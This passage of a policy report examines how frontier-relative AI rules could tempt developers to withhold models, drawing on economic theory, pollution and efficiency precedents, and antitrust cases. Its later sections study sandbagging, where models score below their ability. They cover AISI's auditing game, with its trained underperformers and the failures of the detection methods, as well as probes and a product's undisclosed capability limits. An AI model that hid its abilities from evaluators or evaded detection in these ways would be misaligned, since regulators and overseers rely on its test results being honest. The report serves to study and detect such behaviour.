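Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, and m is the leader's market share. The elasticities e and r measure how strongly customers' demand and rivals' supply respond to price. If the leader has half the market, with e equal to 1 and r equal to 2, then the right-hand side is 2, so the rivals' marginal cost must rise by more than twice as much as the leader's average cost. If the leader has 80% of the market, with the same elasticities, it must rise by more than 3.5 times as much, because the rivals have fewer customers left to lose.

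Reporting duties don't fit this model well. A risk report costs about the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or ten million, so it doesn't affect the cost of serving one more customer and gives B little reason to raise its prices. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory has concentrated on variable costs. A fixed cost helps the leader mainly if it drives a rival out of business or keeps a new one from starting. A $20 million bill could do that to a company with revenue of $50 million a year, but a company that small is unlikely to be taking $275 million a quarter from the leader.

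Some safety duties do raise marginal costs. Anthropic's safeguards against helping with biological weapons include classifiers, which are models that screen conversations for dangerous content. Screening every conversation uses computing power, so a rule requiring it would make each of B's answers more expensive. A would need the same protections on its public model but would have an advantage if its classifiers were cheaper to run.

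Salop and Scheffman thought that raising rivals' costs was often more attractive than predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out competitors. A firm that raises rivals' costs doesn't have to sacrifice profit first and hope to recover it later, and it can benefit even if they stay in the market. They pointed out that a mandatory product standard may cost the firm behind it almost nothing. Withholding a model is closer to predatory pricing in this respect, because the leader gives up sales immediately for an uncertain benefit later.

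A leader that wanted to burden its rivals would therefore usually have cheaper options. It could lobby for a margin of 20 points instead of 10, which would lower the threshold as much as hiding a 10-point improvement, while still selling its best model. It could also choose what to tell the regulator. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019) models when firms seek stricter health and safety standards on their own products, and finds that they can obtain them through the information they provide.

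The theory also assumes one dominant firm and many small competitors. The AI industry has several large companies close together in the lead, so a company that burdens one rival has to share any gain with the others.

### The ratchet effect

In the condition above, sH corresponds to raising rivals' costs. The other term, K, is closer to what economists call the ratchet effect, in which a firm hides its ability so that it isn't given harder targets.

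The idea comes from planned economies. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, writes that planners nearly everywhere used a factory's current output to help set its future targets. A manager who did well one year earned a bonus but also got a higher target the next, so holding back output could make sense.

*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models a planner who can't commit to future targets. A firm has either high or low productivity, and only the firm knows which. In the first year, the planner offers a payment scheme and the firm chooses its output. High output may reveal that the firm is productive, and the planner can then offer less generous terms in the second year. A productive firm may therefore produce as little as an unproductive one would. To discourage this, the planner may have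 to offer a first-year scheme that would be too generous if there were no second year.

An AI developer faces a true ratchet when its own results lead to tougher duties for itself. This can happen under a duty that depends on the developer's lead, or under a fixed capability threshold, where a developer that admits its model has a dangerous ability must add safeguards. The ratchet is less of a problem for A under the example's coverage rule, which covers A in all three cases. A's main reason to hide the model there is the effect on B and C.

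Competition may weaken the ratchet effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment on workers who expect employers to respond to high output by demanding more or cutting pay. The workers held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, but hardly at all when there was. AI companies compete hard for customers, so hiding a good model loses them sales. The comparison isn't exact, because a worker can leave for a better employer, while a developer that wants to sell in Europe can't choose a different regulator.

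### Puller's model of innovation and standards

*The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) combines the ratchet effect with raising rivals' costs. A regulator announces a pollution standard, and firms decide how much to invest in cheaper ways of meeting it. The regulator sees the results and revises the standard to whatever is best for society, and the firms then compete for customers.

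If a firm finds a cheaper method, the regulator will probably tighten the standard, which raises the firm's own costs. The firm has to weigh this against the effect on its rivals, who must meet the same standard and are hurt more by it if they don't have the new method. Puller solved the model numerically for a monopoly and for two competing firms. The standard in the table is the share of pollution per unit that firms must remove, and innovation is measured on the model's own scale.

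| Market | Can the regulator commit in advance? | Standard | Innovation | Share of possible welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | Yes | 0.90 | 0.12 | 98% |
| Monopoly | No | 0.77 | 0 | 83% |
| Two firms | Yes | 0.98 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms | No | 0.97 | 0.08 | 99% |

A monopolist stops innovating when the regulator is free to revise the standard, because any improvement would only bring tougher rules. Two competitors under such a regulator innovate almost as much as they would under a fixed standard. If either held back, the other could innovate and lead the regulator to set a standard that the first would find expensive to meet.

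Under a coverage rule, competition gives the leading AI company a reason to hide its best model. Revealing a better model would raise the threshold and release rivals from their duties, so the leader hurts them by hiding it. In Puller's model, by contrast, innovation tightens the standard for everyone, so a firm hurts its rivals by innovating openly. Puller's competing firms face two effects that push in opposite directions and nearly cancel. For A, sH and K both favour secrecy, and only the lost profit, L, counts against it.

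The model applies more directly to safety technology. If A invents a cheap and reliable safeguard, a regulator may decide that every frontier developer should have one. B would then have to develop its own, so A would gain by showing the safeguard to the regulator as soon as possible. Anthropic's promise to try to match markedly better safety measures could have a similar effect on a small scale, because a competitor that introduced such a measure would put some pressure on Anthropic to follow.

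This incentive depends on rivals being unable to copy the invention easily. In the two-firm version, innovation falls from 0.08 to 0.02 when 60% of each firm's technology spills over to the other, and to zero at 80%. Amodei wants companies to publish safety techniques so that others can adopt them. Publishing is good for safety once the techniques exist, but it removes this commercial reason to invent them.

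Puller warns that the results depend on the chosen equations and numbers, and does not try to generalise them. For example, when one firm's compliance costs are much higher than the other's, the lower-cost firm may innovate heavily to drive its rival out, but if the gap is even larger, the regulator chooses not to regulate. The direction of each effect is therefore a better guide to AI than its size.

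### Has an AI developer done this?

It is not publicly known whether any AI developer has withheld a model to increase its rivals' obligations. Companies have given other reasons for the delays they announced. Anthropic, for example, cited security and alignment for its training delay. It also redacted METR's findings with competitors in mind, but its stated concern was their progress, not their legal duties.

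Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to act in line with its mission. If the company's own account is true, a delay that hurts its revenue or lead doesn't imply that it expected to gain in some other way. Anthropic also recommends, in a footnote to its policy, sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. A company trying to burden them would ask for the opposite, though Anthropic gave up nothing by making the recommendation.

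Companies have had little to gain so far from withholding or delaying a model, because doing so would change rivals' obligations under few rules. California's SB 53 has a fixed compute threshold, the EU's AI Act relies on comparisons between models mainly in disputes and designations, and the American export rule never took full effect. So the lack of a known case is weak evidence about how a leading developer would behave if a frontier-relative rule could keep its competitors' models off the market.

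## Strategic withholding under pollution and energy-efficiency rules

Regulators tied rules to the best performer long before AI. The United States bases its limits on toxic air pollution on the cleanest plants. Japan bases its efficiency targets for appliances on the most efficient one on the market. In two other cases, both about car exhaust, the American government accused carmakers of jointly delaying pollution controls, and Volkswagen cheated in official tests.

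Under the American and Japanese rules, as in Puller's model, a better top result tightens the standard for every firm rather than releasing rivals from their duties. A firm that hides such a result therefore also protects its rivals from a tougher standard, so its motive is probably to avoid that standard itself.

### The cleanest 12 percent

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act governs toxic pollutants such as mercury. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sorts plants into categories and sets separate limits for existing and new ones. The minimum standards appear in the D.C. Circuit's *United States Sugar Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), a federal appeals ruling on industrial boilers:

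- Existing plants must do at least as well as the average of the best-performing 12 percent "for which the Administrator has emissions information".
- If a category has fewer than 30 plants, the average covers the best five for which EPA "has or could reasonably obtain" the information.
- New plants must match the control "achieved in practice by the best controlled similar source".

In a 2007 ruling on brick kilns, available from Justia, the same court explained that EPA first works out these minimums for each pollutant and category. EPA can then set a stricter limit if one is achievable.

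In a large category, the legal reference for existing plants is the recorded frontier, so a very clean plant that EPA knows nothing about doesn't count. In a small category, EPA must also count plants whose figures it could have obtained with reasonable effort. The wording for new plants isn't restricted to what EPA knows or could find out, so it seems to refer to the actual frontier, though EPA can hardly base a limit on a plant it doesn't know about.

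Suppose EPA has figures for 50 boilers, so 12 percent is six of them. The cleanest six emit 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5 units of a pollutant, and the next emits 7. If the owner of the cleanest boiler hides its figures, EPA has figures for 49 boilers, and 12 percent still rounds to six.

| Cleanest boiler's figures | Limit for existing boilers | Limit for new boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Known to EPA | 4 | 1 |
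| Hidden | 5 | 4 |

The limit for new boilers moves three times as far, because it depends on a single plant.

A plant owner would struggle to hide emissions figures. Section 114 of the Clean Air Act lets the EPA order a plant to measure its emissions and hand over the results, and lets inspectors enter the site. Owners can keep trade secrets out of the public file, but not emission data. A similar law could make AI developers report capability scores while protecting their training methods.

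The phrase "could reasonably obtain" would also be useful in an AI rule, since a regulator would have to look for better models instead of waiting for developers to report them. But the phrase would do little without a power like Section 114. Boilers are also easier to find than internal models, because a boiler has a chimney and usually a permit, while a regulator may not know that an internal model exists. The 12 percent rule needs a large category, since 12 percent of seven frontier developers is less than one company.

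### Which boilers count?

In 2011 the EPA issued a rule that produced 202 standards for large boilers. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit found 34 of them unlawful because the EPA had left some boilers out of its calculations. The EPA had placed a boiler in a fuel category if that fuel made up at least 10% of what it burned, but had chosen the best performers only from boilers where that share was at least 90%. A boiler that burned a little coal and a lot of natural gas could therefore be one of the cleanest in its category without affecting the standard. The court held that the EPA had to choose the best performers from the whole category it had defined.

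EPA proposed replacement standards in 2020 and issued them in 2022, using a dataset from around 2013. Environmental groups sued because newer data would have made some limits stricter. EPA answered that the other 168 standards rested on the same dataset and that it wanted to treat similar boilers alike. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit sided with EPA on this point.

The same ruling concerned a boiler in Clewiston, Florida, that U.S. Sugar built between 2016 and 2019 for $65 million. Industry groups described it as the country's best-controlled boiler burning bagasse, the pulp left over from sugarcane. It was built too late to be in a dataset from 2013, so what may have been the best boiler of its kind had no effect on the new limits, although nobody had hidden it. EPA also classed it as "new", as it did every boiler built after June 2010, and the company faced tens of millions of dollars in alterations.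 The court rejected that classification because construction had begun before EPA proposed the 2020 limits.

Both disputes could easily arise over AI. A regulator that defines a group of "most advanced" models and then leaves out the awkward ones would invite the challenge that EPA lost in 2016. The ruling on old data applies less well to AI. Using one dataset for years gives companies some certainty, and it does limited harm if boilers improve slowly. But the AI frontier has recently advanced 14 points a year, so a rule with a 10-point margin and a year-old dataset would set its threshold 24 points below the current frontier.

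Section 112, codified in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, also requires EPA to create a separate category for research facilities where needed to treat them fairly. EPA can then regulate an experimental plant without making every commercial plant match it. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, exempts research models altogether. The U.S. category covers only facilities that make almost nothing for commercial sale, and an AI model that writes its developer's commercial software would have trouble meeting that condition.

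### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan introduced the Top Runner programme in 1998 to improve the efficiency of cars, refrigerators, air conditioners and other products. It covered 11 kinds of product at first and 31 by 2013. According to an official brochure, *Top Runner Program* (2015), the government sets a target through a working group, which measures all the products of one kind on the market, with the industry's help, and finds the most efficient. The group then adds the improvement it expects from new technology and chooses a deadline three to ten years away.

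A manufacturer has to meet the target on average, weighted by sales, so some of its products can fall short. Suppose the best refrigerator uses 200 kilowatt-hours a year and the working group expects a 10% improvement, so the target is 180. A manufacturer could comply if 60% of the refrigerators it sold used 170 and 40% used 195, since 0.6 × 170 + 0.4 × 195 = 180. Importers face the same requirement, according to the International Energy Agency's entry *Top Runner Programme*.

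The most efficient product doesn't always set the target. The working group excludes five kinds of "specialty goods":

- products made mainly to order for a particular use
- products that a company probably sells at a loss to improve its image
- products whose safety and reliability nobody has established
- products that rely on a rare technology with an uncertain future, if using them as the standard would drive ordinary products off the market
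- unusual products with only one or two models in their category

Excluding products sold at a loss prevents a company from using a showpiece to set an impossible target for its competitors. An AI rule might need a similar exclusion, because a developer could raise the reference by demonstrating a model that is too expensive for anyone to use. But a developer that wanted to keep the reference low could abuse such an exclusion by calling its best model experimental. The Japanese government partly guards against this by considering the excluded technology when it estimates future improvement.

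### Did Japanese manufacturers hold back?

A manufacturer with an unusually efficient product has a reason to keep it off the market while the working group takes its measurements, as part of a study that lasts about a year. The resulting target may apply for a long time. *Japan to revise energy-saving targets for air conditioners* (The Nation, 2021) reported that Japan was about to revise its targets for household air conditioners for the first time in 15 years. A manufacturer could in principle give up a year's sales of one product and face an easier target for more than a decade. Competition would limit the benefit, since any rival could release an equally efficient product in the meantime.

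The *Briefing sheet* from METI, the ministry responsible, lists efficiency improvements of 48.8% for petrol cars between 1995 and 2010 and 43.0% for refrigerators between 2005 and 2010. Both are more than double what the government had expected (22.8% and 21.0%). The figure for cars measures distance per litre, so fuel use per kilometre fell by about 33%.

It is less clear why the results were twice as good as expected, because the figures fit three explanations. Manufacturers may have worked harder than anyone foresaw, or the government may have been too cautious about future technology. Manufacturers may also have understated what they could do, since they supply much of the information behind the forecast.

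The figures also don't show how much the programme achieved, because products would have improved somewhat anyway. bigEE, an online guide to energy efficiency, gives a broader estimate of 19% across the product groups by 2009, but it assumes that products met their targets. bigEE also links the programme and its labels to a 9.5% rise in research spending by appliance makers, which is some evidence against the fear that a moving target makes firms stop innovating. It doesn't rule out delayed releases, since a firm can spend more on research and still choose when to sell the results.

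There is better evidence that carmakers moved products into more lenient classes, which they could do without hiding anything. Japan's fuel-economy targets became easier in steps as a car's weight increased. The economists Koichiro Ito and James Sallee found that car models clustered just above the weights at which the target became easier. They estimated that about a tenth of cars had become heavier in response, by about 110 kilograms on average. An AI developer might similarly move an AI model into a more lenient class if a rule had a lower threshold for smaller or more specialised models.

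The biggest difference from AI is that the Japanese government can measure any product on sale and needs no access to prototypes, because the programme takes only products on the market as its starting point. An AI rule with that limit would be just as easy to apply but would miss internal models. Japan also wants every manufacturer to catch up with the leader, while a coverage rule is meant to identify the leaders and give them extra duties.

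### The carmakers' case of 1969

One firm acting alone can keep a standard low only if its competitors don't reveal equally good technology. In January 1969 the US Justice Department filed a civil suit accusing General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association of conspiring to prevent such competition. According to Time, the department accused them of "hindering and delaying" pollution controls since as early as 1953, although the government had encouraged them to work together on such devices. The alleged conspiracy also covered buying outsiders' patents.

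A 1960 California law gave the carmakers a possible motive to delay. It would make exhaust controls compulsory on new cars once the state had certified at least two workable devices, so a carmaker that produced one would have helped trigger the requirement for the whole industry. In 1964 the state certified four devices from independent manufacturers. The carmakers had said that their own controls wouldn't be ready before the 1967 models, but they then fitted them to the 1966 models. This suggests that they could have moved faster, though it doesn't prove that they had agreed not to.

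No court decided whether they had. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, recounts that a grand jury investigated for 18 months without issuing an indictment. The government and the companies then negotiated a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. States and cities objected because they wanted a trial, or at least an admission of liability, to help them claim triple damages. The companies refused to admit anything, and the judge approved the decree in October 1969. The Justice Department kept the evidence, which claimants could seek by subpoena.

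Private lawsuits didn't settle the matter either. In the 1973 ruling *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the judge noted that the plaintiffs had conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue. The public record contains an accusation, some suggestive timing and a promise about future conduct, though the case is often described as proven suppression.

The decree may be more useful as a precedent. The Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982) summarises the original terms, which barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) relaxed these terms. It still banned agreements to delay installing devices or to stop companies from making individual statements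 to regulators. But it allowed lawful joint research, and the companies could agree to restrict publicity about research if they filed a copy of the agreement with the Antitrust Division.

That filing requirement would suit AI developers, who may have good reasons to jointly keep a discovery secret, especially if it helps attackers. Officials would see the agreement and could object to it. A similar ban on joint delay would not apply to a developer that withheld a model on its own, or to several that stayed silent without an agreement. The history of the exhaust devices is also only partly comparable. An independent AI developer can prove that a capability is achievable by releasing a model that has it, but the release doesn't reveal which other companies already had such a model.

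### The 2026 suit against AI developers

In a related case, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, 2026, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The alleged agreement formed mainly on September 12, when Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and the leaders of the other three companies publicly supported it. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down.

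The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Their leaders had already taken somewhat different positions on the legal issue, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had acknowledged the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the company did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

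Both suits accuse competitors of agreeing to go slower, but the resemblance is limited. The Justice Department believed the carmakers were holding back equipment that would have protected the public, whereas the AI companies say they aim to protect the public by holding back potentially dangerous capabilities. The carmakers allegedly conspired in private, while Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the AI companies are accused of agreeing in public. The 2026 plaintiffs also don't object to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for regulation.

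Nothing in these reports suggests that the companies agreed to hide models from a regulator or to influence a threshold. But the suit could still affect frontier-relative rules, because developers that fear antitrust claims may be reluctant to tell one another how capable their unreleased models are, even when one of them has a duty that depends on that information. They could each report to a government body instead.

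### Volkswagen's test software

Volkswagen cheated to make its diesel cars seem cleaner than they were. The American limit on nitrogen oxides was a fixed number, not one tied to the best performer. An AI developer that sandbagged would make its model seem less capable than it is. In both cases, the product behaves differently when it is being tested.

The official American test took place in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It switched on the full emission controls during the test and reduced them on the road.

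In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group. They drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the equipment and the roads probably did not cause the Volkswagens' high readings. Both Volkswagens had passed tests in the California regulator's laboratory.

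The researchers published their results in May 2014, but Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California regulators found in 2015 that the updated cars still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception that September, after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models for sale. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software. Unlike in the 1969 case, the wrongdoing is established, because the company pleaded guilty to American criminal charges in 2017 and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

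The method also works well for AI models on sale. A tester can buy access under another name, set tasks that resemble ordinary work and compare the results with the official scores. If customers regularly get much better performance than the regulator did, the regulator has a reason to investigate.

With AI models, though, the comparison would rarely be as clear. Ordinary measurement error can't explain emissions 15 times the limit, but a model may score 10 points higher because a tester gave it more time or better tools. The researchers also had the car for the length of the test, and Volkswagen couldn't change it remotely without their knowledge. A closed AI model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can alter it overnight or try to recognise the tester's account. Only open-weight models offer testers the same security that the researchers had with the car.

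Researchers could test Volkswagen's cars on the road only because the company had sold them, and the regulators' most effective threat was to keep its next models off the market. Neither the tests nor the threat would work on an AI model that its developer uses only internally.

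## Detecting models that score below their ability

When a model gets a surprisingly low score, a regulator has to work out whether the model really is that weak. There are four main explanations:

- The model lacks the ability.
- The tester elicited it badly, for example by allowing too little time or the wrong tools.
- The developer arranged for it to underperform.
- The model underperformed by itself, without anyone at the company intending it.

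The last two are both sandbagging, and it can be hard to tell which has happened. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer may try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but only suppress it. The developer would then honestly report a low score for a model that still had the ability.

There is little sign so far that models sandbag unprompted in ordinary use. According to the law firm CMS in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models could underperform when prompted to, but had no evidence yet of them trying it spontaneously. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging either, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). But Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning,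 which the company takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

### Repeating the test

The simplest check is to repeat the developer's procedure. If the regulator gets a much higher score with the same prompts, tools and budget, the reported score was wrong. If it gets the same score, it learns only that the developer described the test accurately, because a model that underperforms under those conditions will probably do so again.

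In their scoring study for the AI Act, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose making poor elicitation difficult on written tests by specifying the procedure in detail, including the number of runs. They expect this to be harder for tests of agents, where the result depends heavily on the software around the model.

Safeguards can also lower a score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Fable 5's safeguards blocked some test questions, so evaluators got either a refusal or an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks trigger the safeguards, Fable 5 solves 70 of the other 80, and Opus 4.8 solves 10 of the 20. Fable 5's score is 70% if refusals count as failures, 80% if Opus 4.8's answers count, and 87.5% if the evaluator drops the 20 tasks. A regulator should ask for a version without safeguards, but the public evaluators couldn't get one because Anthropic had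 not released Claude Mythos 5 to the public.

Hidden test sets can show whether a developer trained a model to fail particular questions. Suppose a model gets 60% on 200 published questions and 72% on 200 unpublished ones of equal difficulty. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. Leaked answers can't explain it, because they would raise the score on the published questions. But if the model underperforms in the whole subject, both scores fall, and comparing them won't reveal the problem.

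A tester can also ask a model similar questions with and without giving it a reason to fail. In *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers warned models that a high score would lead to the removal of some of their abilities. A drop in the score after such a warning shows that a model tends to underperform when it has a motive, but not that it did so on any particular official test.

### AISI's auditing study

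The most thorough trial of detection methods is Taylor and colleagues' study, which AISI ran as a contest. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. The other three performed normally but had harmless quirks, such as switching languages while reasoning. A team of evaluators then had to find the underperforming models without knowing how each model was trained. For comparison, they had a small model they knew was normal.

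The evaluators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They then had 80 more person-hours in which they could also train the models. The table shows the probability they gave each model of sandbagging. To win, they had to give every sandbagger at least 90% and every normal model at most 50%.

| Model | What it was | Estimate before training | Estimate after training |
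|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Normal | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Normal | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Normal | 95% | 95% |

Before training, the evaluators caught Oak, one of the two sandbaggers, but wrongly accused all three normal models. They were confident that Cedar, the other sandbagger, was the only model fit for release. Training let them catch Cedar and clear Maple, but they then missed Oak. They ended with two correct verdicts out of five, slightly worse than chance. Their percentage estimates probably overstate their confidence, because the rules rewarded extreme estimates.

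The training worked much better than the verdicts suggest. The evaluators took one question that a model had struggled with and trained the model repeatedly on a stronger model's correct answer. If the model had been scoring below its ability, its score on the whole test should then jump. One example restored full performance in both sandbaggers. The evaluators ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking test, but the researchers confirmed that result afterwards.

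Training removed sandbagging more reliably than it proved that a model had been sandbagging, because normal models improved too. Baobab, which was not sandbagging, gained 10 percentage points on GPQA-diamond, the test of hard science questions. The gain from training can also overstate how much a model was underperforming. Oak's score on the hacking test rose by about 35 points, although it had been underperforming by only 13.

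Training sometimes teaches a model the answer instead of recovering an ability. Most of the models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe after one example, because the computer opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the winning moves.

The method may be hardest to use on the most capable models, which matter most for a frontier-relative rule. In the study, Claude models stronger than the five under test supplied the correct answers. No stronger model can do this for the most capable model in existence, so human experts would have to write the answers, and open-ended research may have no correct answer to copy. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that outside testers often lack the access needed to train a model.

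It is also unclear how well these results apply to real cases. The researchers trained their models directly to underperform, which is closer to what a dishonest developer would do than to a model underperforming on its own. Such a model might be easier to catch if it reasoned openly about doing so, or harder if it resisted training. Five models and one team of evaluators are also too few to estimate an error rate. In an easier practice round with five other models, the evaluators caught one of the two sandbagging models and flagged none of the normal ones.

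The study did weaken the claim in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) that a rise in score after random changes to a model's parameters is a "reliable" signal of sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues made such changes, the best score was on average 9% above the usual one on tests where a model was sandbagging, and 4% above it where the model performed well. The difference between these gains is too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger.

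### Scores that don't fit the pattern

A regulator can also compare a low score with the score that other evidence predicts. A model that excels at chemistry but fails easy biology questions deserves a closer look, though its developer may have left biology texts out of the training data for safety.

The same reasoning works within a single test. Suppose a model of a certain ability should pass an easy question 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time. It then has a 72% chance of passing the easy question and failing the hard one, but only a 2% chance of the reverse. Many such reversals suggest that something is wrong, though a single one means little.

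Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tried this on safety benchmarks, which measure behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. They estimated the difficulty of each question from the answers of up to 192 models. They then told models to act more cautiously than usual, either throughout a test or only on some questions, and set the detection threshold so that 10% of normal models would be flagged. The method caught 90–97% of runs in which a model changed its behaviour on only some questions, but just 35% of runs in which it changed throughout, because a consistent change looks much like a different level of ability.

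A comparison with each model's earlier scores raised detection to 94–97% for both kinds, but the most capable model is often new and has no earlier scores. Detection rates may also be lower for real sandbagging. These models underperformed because they were told to, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that models trained to underperform may be harder to catch.

A false alarm rate of 10% is high when sandbagging is rare. If 1 model in 20 sandbags and the test catches 95% of those, the share of alarms that are genuine is

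(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 33%

Two out of three alarms would then be for normal models, so an alarm is a good reason to retest a model but a poor basis for accusing its developer.

The same study describes a way to check whether a developer has submitted a weaker model than the one it sells. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared answers to 500 questions with earlier records and correctly identified 13 of 14 models.

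Multiple-choice tests allow another check, which psychologists use on patients who may be faking memory loss. Someone who knows nothing should guess about 25 of 100 four-option questions correctly. The chance of getting 12 or fewer right is about one in a thousand, so a score that low suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But Cacioli found in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer, so this check could easily miss them.

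Training compute is a less precise guide to capability. A low score after a large training run is suspicious, but the developer may have used poor data or made mistakes. Hobbhahn and colleagues concede that predicting capability from scale is still "elusive". AISI's evaluators were wrongly suspicious of Yew because it scored lower than they expected for a model of its apparent size. Yew was a copy of their own small comparison model with extra layers that did nothing.

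### Looking inside the model

A tester with enough access can look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to distinguish a model's activity when it gives true answers from its activity when it gives false ones. In the 2025 study, probes gave consistently high readings for Cedar, whose written answers had not looked deceptive. The evaluators didn't trust the probes enough to act on these readings, partly because harmless quirks in other models also produced high readings.

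A more recent AISI study, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), gives them further reason for caution. The researchers trained 13 models to hide something about their behaviour, and checked that the models acknowledged it in their reasoning. Two of the models deliberately did badly at maths. The researchers then asked each model about its behaviour and measured how well four detectors could tell lies from truthful answers. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of truthful answers cleared, so guessing would score 0.5.

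| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| New probe, used after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, an AI model that reads the tested model's reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. That score overstates how well the detector works, because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the deception.

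Cooney and colleagues also re-examined an earlier probe that reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. After they corrected a discrepancy in how its threshold was set, it caught 73%. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though the detectors may be useful alongside other methods. Even a perfect lie detector would not reveal that a tester had set too small a budget, or that a developer had submitted a weaker model.

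### Limits that no test found

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately made the model less effective at helping users develop frontier AI and did not tell them, though its aim was not to mislead a regulator. Fortune (2026) reports that the model still answered these requests, and that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A tester who sent 1,000 typical requests would have had a 26% chance of sending an affected one, and might not have noticed anything odd about the answer.

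The public learned of the limits from Anthropic's own documentation. After an outcry, the company apologised within two days and promised to make the limits visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). People who made requests that fell under the limits would instead be openly switched to Claude Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

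If a company didn't disclose such limits, a whistleblower might. An employee can supply evidence that tests can't, such as a higher score that the company never reported or a message asking for a low one. The regulator could then repeat the test with the settings the employee described. But whistleblowers can report only what they know, so they are unlikely to help if the tester made an honest mistake or the model underperformed by itself.

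### The EU study's remedies

Each remedy that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose would deal with only some cases of deliberate underperformance. The threat of a damaged reputation doesn't deter a developer when the scores are confidential or the model has no customers. Even when scores are public, the threat is weak for dangerous abilities, because few customers will think less of a model that is bad at designing pathogens, and some will take the low score as a sign of safety. The reaction to Fable 5 shows that damage to a company's reputation can discipline it quickly, but only after people find out.

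The ban on training on the test questions would apply to training that lowers scores as well as training that raises them. But a developer could weaken a model in a whole subject without using the test questions. It could also lower the model's scores without any training, by testing it in a way that doesn't draw out its full ability.

Giving precedence to the regulator's higher score is the strongest of these remedies, because the regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone cheated. But the remedy requires the regulator to use the developer's stated methods, which would apparently rule out a score recovered through further training, the method that worked best in AISI's study. A regulator that adopted this remedy would do well to drop that requirement.

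### Why high scores prove more than low ones

A model that solves a hundred hard problems it has never seen, without help, has the ability to solve them, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have it without the tester bringing it out. A score achieved without cheating is therefore a lower limit on what a model can do. Better elicitation can raise that lower limit, but it can never establish an upper limit.

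Low scores can still be good evidence. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain dangerous skill, and its methods would reveal the skill 90% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to

(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80) ≈ 2.4%

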